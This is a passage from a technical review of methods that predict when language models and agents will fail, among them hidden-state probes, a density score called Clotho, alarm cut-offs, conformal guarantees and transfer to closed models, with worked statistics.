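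*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt-based and output-based methods on factual and exam questions, using seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Outputs per new question | Training data | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | none | 0.804 | 0.663 |
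| Probe on the last prompt token | 0 | correctness labels | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Predicted spread of answers | 0 | 32 outputs per training question | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The probe nearly matched semantic entropy on TriviaQA and slightly outperformed it on MMLU, without generating any output for a new question. For these models, someone who already has a few thousand labelled questions would gain little by sampling 32 answers to each new one.

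The last method is useful when labels are unavailable. A small neural network takes the last prompt state as input and predicts a Gaussian mixture that describes where the model's answers would fall in an embedding space. The more widely the predicted answers spread, the higher the risk. Clotho also uses a mixture, but to describe passing inputs rather than possible answers to one question. The network can give different risks to two questions even if the model repeats a wrong answer to both, because it also learns from similar questions.

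### Reading the first few tokens

A user can also let the model start its answer and stop it early if it seems likely to be wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this at cut-offs from 16 to 128 output tokens, on logic problems whose answers could run to 448 tokens. The main test used the first 48 tokens and kept only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

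This result did not require hidden states. A fine-tuned text model that read the same prompt and 48 tokens reached 0.770, so a user without access to the model's internals could do about as well by training a separate text model.

The earlier comparison with question features showed that difficulty explains part of the signal, but the opening tokens also added predictive information beyond the prompt. On a second set of problems, adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens improved a classifier from 0.709 to 0.758, even though it already had the question features, token confidence and the last prompt state.

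The probe could also compare two answers to the same question, which a score based only on the prompt cannot do. It gave the correct answer the better score in 74% of 73 pairs. In a larger set of pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer stated its conclusion first and 52% of the time otherwise, so it may mostly detect when the model states its conclusion too early.

Even fewer tokens may be enough. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that reads only four reasoning tokens. The probabilities for the first output token, which the model computes before it generates anything, can also help predict failure. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the entropy of these probabilities with a trained probe for predicting which questions will get no correct answer in six samples.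 Entropy did as well as the probe with Qwen (0.879 and 0.877), but the probe was ahead by 0.15 with Llama and 0.11 with Gemma.

Once the output is complete, hidden states may add little. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from the prompt, the answer text, token scores and agreement between samples, then added hidden states from the answer. When the models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, this raised the detector's AUROC by only about 0.004, even though the hidden states alone scored above 0.91. On multiple-choice questions, it raised AUROC by 0.039 for Llama and 0.028 for Qwen. In the logic experiment, the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept once four complete answers were available.

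### From a score to an alarm

A ranking becomes a decision when someone chooses a cut-off and treats every input above it as risky. Suppose the scores of passing inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of failing inputs follow one with mean δ and the same standard deviation. As in the earlier one-number example, the AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

An AUROC of 0.716, Clotho's average, gives δ/√2 = 0.571 and δ = 0.81. A cut-off at 1.28 flags 10% of the passing inputs. The share of failures above it is

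1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.81) = 1 − Φ(0.47) = 0.32

The alarm therefore catches about 32% of failures. What this means in practice depends on how many failures there are:

| Among 1,000 inputs | 200 failures | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 64 | 6 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 44% | 6% |
| Failure rate among inputs not flagged | 16% | 1.5% |

The alarm separates failures from non-failures equally well in both columns. It multiplies the odds of failure by 0.32/0.10, or 3.2. With 200 failures, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:5. With 20, they rise from 1:49 to about 1:15.

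The calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width, but very different curves can have the same AUROC. If 43% of failures score higher than every passing input and the rest have the same score distribution as passing inputs, the AUROC is still 0.716, but the alarm catches 49% of failures. If instead 43% of passing inputs score lower than every failure and the rest have the same score distribution as failures, the alarm catches only 18%.

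The calculation also assumes that the cut-off flags 10% of new passing inputs and that the AUROC stays the same when failures are rarer. A tester should set the cut-off on passing inputs that weren't used to fit the density model, because the model will usually give lower surprise scores to the inputs it was fitted on.

### Choosing inputs to test

Testing requires the least from a score, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary check and a missed failure leaves the tester no worse off than without the score. The score only needs to rank many failures near the top. Clotho's score did this, with about 80% of its hundred top-ranked inputs failing.

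Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts to decide which to run again, an approach that suits rare failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five runs but a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150. Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so they trained a classifier on the results of five runs and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed.

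The top 10% of these prompts contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B. For Qwen, 41% of the top group failed at least once in the deeper test, compared with 16% of all the prompts that had passed five runs. Running only the top group 150 times would take about 74,000 outputs instead of 738,000, but it would miss about three-quarters of the hidden failures.

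The classifier used the prompts' wording and text embeddings, but no hidden states from the tested models. A simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen. Its top 10% contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random selection, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier. Clotho does the reverse and measures distance from successes. A density score would have to beat both the classifier and the similarity ranking to justify reading the model's internals.

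### Sending inputs to review

Flagging prompts for human review requires a more precise predictor, because reviewers have limited time and will stop trusting alarms that are usually wrong. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested a probe for this purpose on prompts with deleted, replaced or misspelt words, or with irrelevant sentences inserted. The probe predicted failure from the last prompt token's state in an early layer. The tests covered three kinds of question and five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

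When the probe flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, it caught between 16.4% and 33.4% of failures, depending on the model. Between 57.6% and 76.6% of the flagged prompts failed. Flagging 10% of prompts at random would catch about 10% of failures, so the probe caught 1.6 to 3.3 times as many.

The high share of correct alarms depends on failures being common. This share equals the failure rate multiplied by the improvement over chance, so the failure rate must have been at least 0.576/3.34, or about 17%. If only 2% of prompts failed, at most 7% of alarms would be correct with the same improvement.

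Garg and Beck also pooled prompts with damage to between 10% and 100% of the editable text. More heavily damaged prompts fail more often, so the probe could do well just by detecting the damage. Separate probes distinguished damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly. A warning based on damage would still help a service that receives badly scanned documents, but it would do little to show which of two clean prompts is riskier.

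### Abstaining, and what a guarantee covers

Abstaining is harder still, because the user relies on every answer the system gives. In the example with 200 failures, the alarm lowers the failure rate only from 20% to 16%. To reach 10%, the system would have to refuse about 520 of the 1,000 inputs, and 368 of those would have passed.

Output-based signals can be better for choosing which answers to refuse. In the logic experiment, a probe that read the reasoning up to the final answer line reached 92.6% accuracy on the 70% of answers it rated most reliable, though the model had to write nearly the whole answer first. Length and token confidence alone reached 88.4%.

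Conformal prediction is a way to choose a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming bell curves. For a surprise score, it could work as follows:

1. Set aside 99 passing inputs that played no part in fitting the density model.
2. Sort their surprise scores from lowest to highest.
3. Flag a new input if its score is above the 90th.

When a new passing input is ranked with the 99 held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. This guarantee requires the new and held-out inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. Inputs chosen by Clotho's selection rules would not meet this requirement. The 10% is also an average over possible held-out sets, so a particular set can give a higher rate.

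This procedure limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many failures it catches. To catch at least 90% of failures, a tester would set aside 99 failing inputs and put the cut-off at their tenth-lowest score. In the bell-curve example, this cut-off would flag 68% of passing inputs. If only 2% of inputs failed, the tester would have to label about 5,000 random inputs to find 99 failures.

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used a related method to skip generation where possible. They trained probes on the last prompt token to predict which answer Llama 3.1 8B would choose after writing an explanation. If a probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction without generating any text. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation as usual. Across 27 classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy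 by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Their cut-off was the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on held-out data were correct. They present this as a provable guarantee, but the usual conformal guarantee applies to all new inputs taken together, not specifically to the ones a system answers. A cut-off picked this way can also meet the 90% target by luck. If 20 held-out predictions are above it and the probe's true accuracy there is 75%, at least 18 will be correct about 9% of the time. In their test of predicting whether the model would follow a JSON format, accuracy fell to 84% on one dataset.

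*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives separate guarantees for how often the model answers and how often those answers are correct. With this method, the model's answers were correct 75% of the time on average over six datasets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its cut-off on held-out data, but does not claim a conformal guarantee, for instance if the inputs change.

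A guarantee doesn't make a weak score useful. Ashok and May's probes could predict which option the model would choose, but not whether that option would be wrong. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AUROC of 0.679 that Phillips and colleagues' probe had on MMLU, because a score can rank inputs better than chance and still have no cut-off at which 90% of its predictions are correct. Without such a cut-off, the system has to leave every input to the model.

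## Does the score carry over to other models, reasoning models and agents?

Clotho needs a model's hidden states, which users of closed commercial models cannot see. Yoon and colleagues tested whether scores from small open models could be used to rank inputs for three closed ones. On average, the hundred highest-scoring inputs contained 42.5 failures, compared with 18.7 in a hundred chosen at random.

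### Borrowing a score from an open model

For each of the eight tasks, Yoon and colleagues fitted Clotho as usual to an open model (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B), using 500 inputs labelled with that model's results. They then used the scores to rank inputs for three closed models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They sent 2,000 queries to each closed model to find out which inputs failed, but did not use the answers to rank the inputs.

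The table gives averages over the eight tasks. The last two columns also average over the three closed models.

| Source of the ranking | Correlation with its own pass rates | Correlation with closed models' pass rates | Closed-model failures in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.31 | 166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.27 | 155 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.34 | 0.23 | 146 |
| Random order | – | – | 95 |

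In 70 of the 72 combinations of task, open model and closed model, the open model's top 500 inputs contained more of the closed model's failures than 500 inputs in a random order. Some gains were large, as in spelling, where Claude failed 187 of Gemma's top 500 inputs, compared with 59 in a random order.

The scores transferred badly on JSON repair, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.20. The 500 inputs that Mistral's score ranked riskiest contained 7.9 GPT failures on average, compared with 14.9 in a random order, and 9.8 Gemini failures, compared with 15.9. Yet Mistral's score predicted Mistral's own JSON failures better than Gemma's or Llama's predicted theirs. GPT failed on only about 3% of the JSON inputs, evidently often ones that Mistral's score rated as safe.

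On the odd-number task, Gemma's ranking was barely better than a random order at finding GPT's failures, with 103.4 in the top 500 against 103.3. Llama's and Mistral's rankings each found about 242. For Claude, Gemma's ranking was the best of the three. A tester therefore can't choose an open model by how well its ranking predicts that model's own failures, and would have to check some of the closed model's answers first.

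The transfer test compares Clotho only with random order, so it doesn't show whether a ranking by prompt length would have transferred just as well.

### Difficulty that models share

The transfer suggests that part of Clotho's score measures difficulty that many models share, not just weaknesses peculiar to the open model. In 12 of the 72 combinations, the score had a higher correlation with the closed model's pass rates than with the open model's own. On parts of speech, for example, Mistral's score had a correlation of 0.14 with Mistral's pass rates and 0.23 with GPT's.

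Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, studied shared difficulty more directly by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used the question's hidden states from either that model or a different one. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. On the full test sets, another model's hidden states usually worked about as well as the model's own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that two models with 70 billion parameters or more were about equally good at predicting each other's correctness.

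This could happen because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. In Ashuach and colleagues' study, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. The researchers therefore also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now had a small advantage on factual questions (0.015 to 0.034 AUROC in a version of the test that included a larger model for comparison), but none on mathematics questions.

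A plausible reason is that one model may have memorised a fact that another has not, while the steps that make a calculation hard are the same for both. If a tester uses an open model's score on a closed model, the score should therefore find inputs that are hard for most models, but it may miss gaps in the closed model's knowledge that the open model doesn't share.

A tester could capture the closed model's own weaknesses more closely by keeping the open model's vectors and labelling the inputs with the closed model's results. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) did this with trained classifiers, which used hidden states from the open model Qwen3.5 122B to predict whether each model would answer correctly. The AUROC was 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a second group of nine models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the mean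 AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a classifier that used text embeddings.

These figures are not comparable with Clotho's, because each one combines several benchmarks. The second group answered ordinary multiple-choice questions, programming problems and the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising which benchmark a question came from. Still, the same labelling would work for a density model, which would then model the inputs that the closed model passes. Yoon and colleagues did not test this version. It would also cost more, because labelling would require thousands of answers from the paid model.

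### When most of the work comes after the prompt

A reasoning model writes a long chain of working before it answers, so the prompt's hidden state comes before most of the computation that decides the outcome. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how this affects their probes using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the probes' AUROCs, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, for predicting whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct.

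| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Small neural network | Word counts (TF-IDF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The model became more accurate as it reasoned for longer, but the linear probe got worse at predicting its failures. At high effort, the neural network reached an AUROC of 0.76 from the same hidden states, so those states still contained information about failure that did not lie along a single direction. On programming problems, where the model's accuracy barely changed with effort, the linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

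Like the neural network, a Gaussian mixture can pick up patterns that no single direction captures, so the network's result is mildly encouraging for density scores. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues used the network to predict success rates on contest problems, it did worse than the linear probe. Its correlation with those rates fell from 0.44 at low effort to 0.11 at high effort, while the probe's fell from 0.58 to 0.40. A density score can also use a nonlinear pattern only if the failures lie away from the passing inputs. Neither research group fitted a density model to a reasoning model, and Yoon and colleagues say their results may not hold for such models.

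Measurement error may explain part of the decline in those correlations. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS only five times on each problem. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time has a 77% chance of being solved in all five runs, and it then looks the same as one the model always solves. As the model becomes more reliable, chance has a larger effect on the ranking. The hidden states still predicted well how hard the problems were for students, with a correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 at every level of effort.

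Chance during generation also limits how well any prompt-based score can predict failures. Suppose a model solves half of its prompts 95% of the time and the other half 35% of the time. A score that exactly matched these rates would have an AUROC of 0.83 for predicting the outcome of a single run. If longer reasoning raises the lower rate to 85%, a score that matched the new rates would have an AUROC of 0.64, because the two groups' success rates are much closer and chance matters more.

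Majority votes remove much of that chance, so it can't explain the whole decline in the table. But with a success rate of 85%, about 99% of the harder prompts would pass under Clotho's majority rule, leaving almost no failing inputs to find.

The prompt can still be useful for planning. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) used a small open model with 4 billion parameters to predict from each prompt how well larger reasoning models would do on it. The small model's hidden states predicted success with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.81 across nine datasets. They also predicted how many tokens each reasoning model would write, which depended mostly on the problem. On eight of the datasets, using both predictions to choose a model for each prompt cost 9% to 33% less than assuming a fixed length for each model, at the same accuracy.

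A long predicted answer doesn't necessarily mean the model is likely to fail. Harder problems needed more tokens on most of the mathematics and programming datasets, but difficulty explained less than a fifth of the variation in length on knowledge questions.

### Failures that begin during the reasoning

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, worked out when a wrong answer became inevitable. They cut a failed chain of reasoning at many points, let the model continue several times from each, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. If the rate was 10% or lower from some point onwards, they treated the attempt as lost from there. This gave three types of failure:

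- In a capability gap, the attempt is already lost at the start.
- In a failure with one fatal step, the model could still have succeeded until partway through.
- In a near miss, it could still have succeeded at every point they checked.

Only failures caused by a capability gap are more or less settled once the model has read the prompt, so a pre-generation score has the best chance of predicting those. Capability gaps made up more than half of the failures of Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the same model might well have solved the problem on another attempt.

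Subhnil and colleagues also tried something close to a density score on the reasoning itself. For each step of a failed attempt, they measured how far its hidden state was from the states in correct attempts at the same problem. This distance did not distinguish the fatal step from the others, with an AUROC near 0.5 (chance level) at every layer they tested.

That test covered only 76 attempts by Qwen3 4B, and some of the stored hidden states came from slightly too early in the text. The task was also to identify the fatal step, which is harder than predicting whether the attempt will fail. The result is evidence against using one simple distance, but it doesn't rule out that a better density model would work.

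Predicting the final outcome early seems to be easier. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that used the hidden state after the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, about 98% of its AUROC with the full reasoning. For a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the AUROC was 0.686. But a probe can do well this early just by recognising hard problems. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that hidden states generally contain limited information about the reasoning to come, which makes that explanation more likely.

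### A hard task or a bad run?

The difference matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps and use tools such as a code editor. An agent can fail because its task is too hard, or because it goes wrong on a task that it usually completes. (In studies of agents, a "task" is a single problem, such as one bug to fix, whereas each of Clotho's tasks contains thousands of inputs.)

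Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent tried to fix each one ten times and succeeded nine times on the first bug and once on the second. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first bug a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. There are ten failed and ten successful attempts, which form 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties, so

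AUROC = (81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90

All attempts at the same bug get the same score, so the AUROC within each bug is 0.5. Clotho would have the same limitation if it scored only the opening prompt, because all ten attempts at a bug start from the same prompt and therefore the same hidden state. Its score could help someone decide which bugs to give the agent, but not which attempt to stop.

The researchers then separated the two abilities in about 80,000 recorded attempts by agents based on three Llama 3 models. The first predictor in the table uses only how often the same model's other attempts at the task failed. The other predictors use the agent's visible behaviour so far, such as error messages and repeated actions.

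| Information used | AUROC over all attempts | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| Results of other attempts | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

A high overall AUROC can therefore come almost entirely from identifying which tasks are hard. Hidden states did not help much either. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after one to ten turns of work on programming tasks. Within the same task, the average AUROC was about 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. The Laguna data were enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

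Failures were also harder to predict for stronger agents. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This is only an association, because the models also differed in other ways, but it fits the decline Lugoloobi and colleagues saw with longer reasoning.

Knowing which tasks are hard was still useful. Laguna's and Qwen's success rates on the same 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so one model's record could help choose tasks for the other. When the researchers replayed Qwen's recorded attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of them. Starting with the tasks that Laguna solved most often, relative to the number of tokens Qwen used on them, solved 167. Stopping attempts that looked likely to fail would have required a much better predictor to be useful. In a similar replay with Laguna,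 it helped only once the predictor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

A density score could in principle estimate the difficulty of tasks that no model has tried, but it would need to beat simpler methods. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.786 on a set of programming tasks using only the problem descriptions.

Yoon and colleagues suggest applying Clotho before each of an agent's actions, which might catch an agent that is about to call a tool with invalid arguments or has misread a tool's output. Each kind of step would need its own reference set, and someone would have to judge individual steps, since a successful attempt can include bad ones. In the closest existing test, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got discouraging results from a released monitor that, like Clotho, models only one class of examples. Its within-task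 AUROC reached just 0.55 to 0.57, and only late in the attempt.

### Which models the evidence covers

The density score itself has the narrowest evidence. The table lists the main models whose failures each method has predicted from hidden states.

| Method | Source of the hidden states | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Density (Clotho) | The same model | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |
| Density (Clotho) | Another, open model | GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
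| Trained classifier | The same model | GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as an agent |
| Trained classifier | Another, open model | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The classifiers were tested on models from earlier in the year, which are closer to these than the models used to test Clotho. The closed models in Clotho's tests were small and inexpensive, and they failed on about 19% of the inputs. A much stronger model might pass nearly all of the same spelling and JSON inputs, so a tester would first have to find harder ones. Open reasoning models such as GPT-OSS would be a good place to start, because researchers can read their hidden states and compare Clotho with a probe at each level of reasoning effort.
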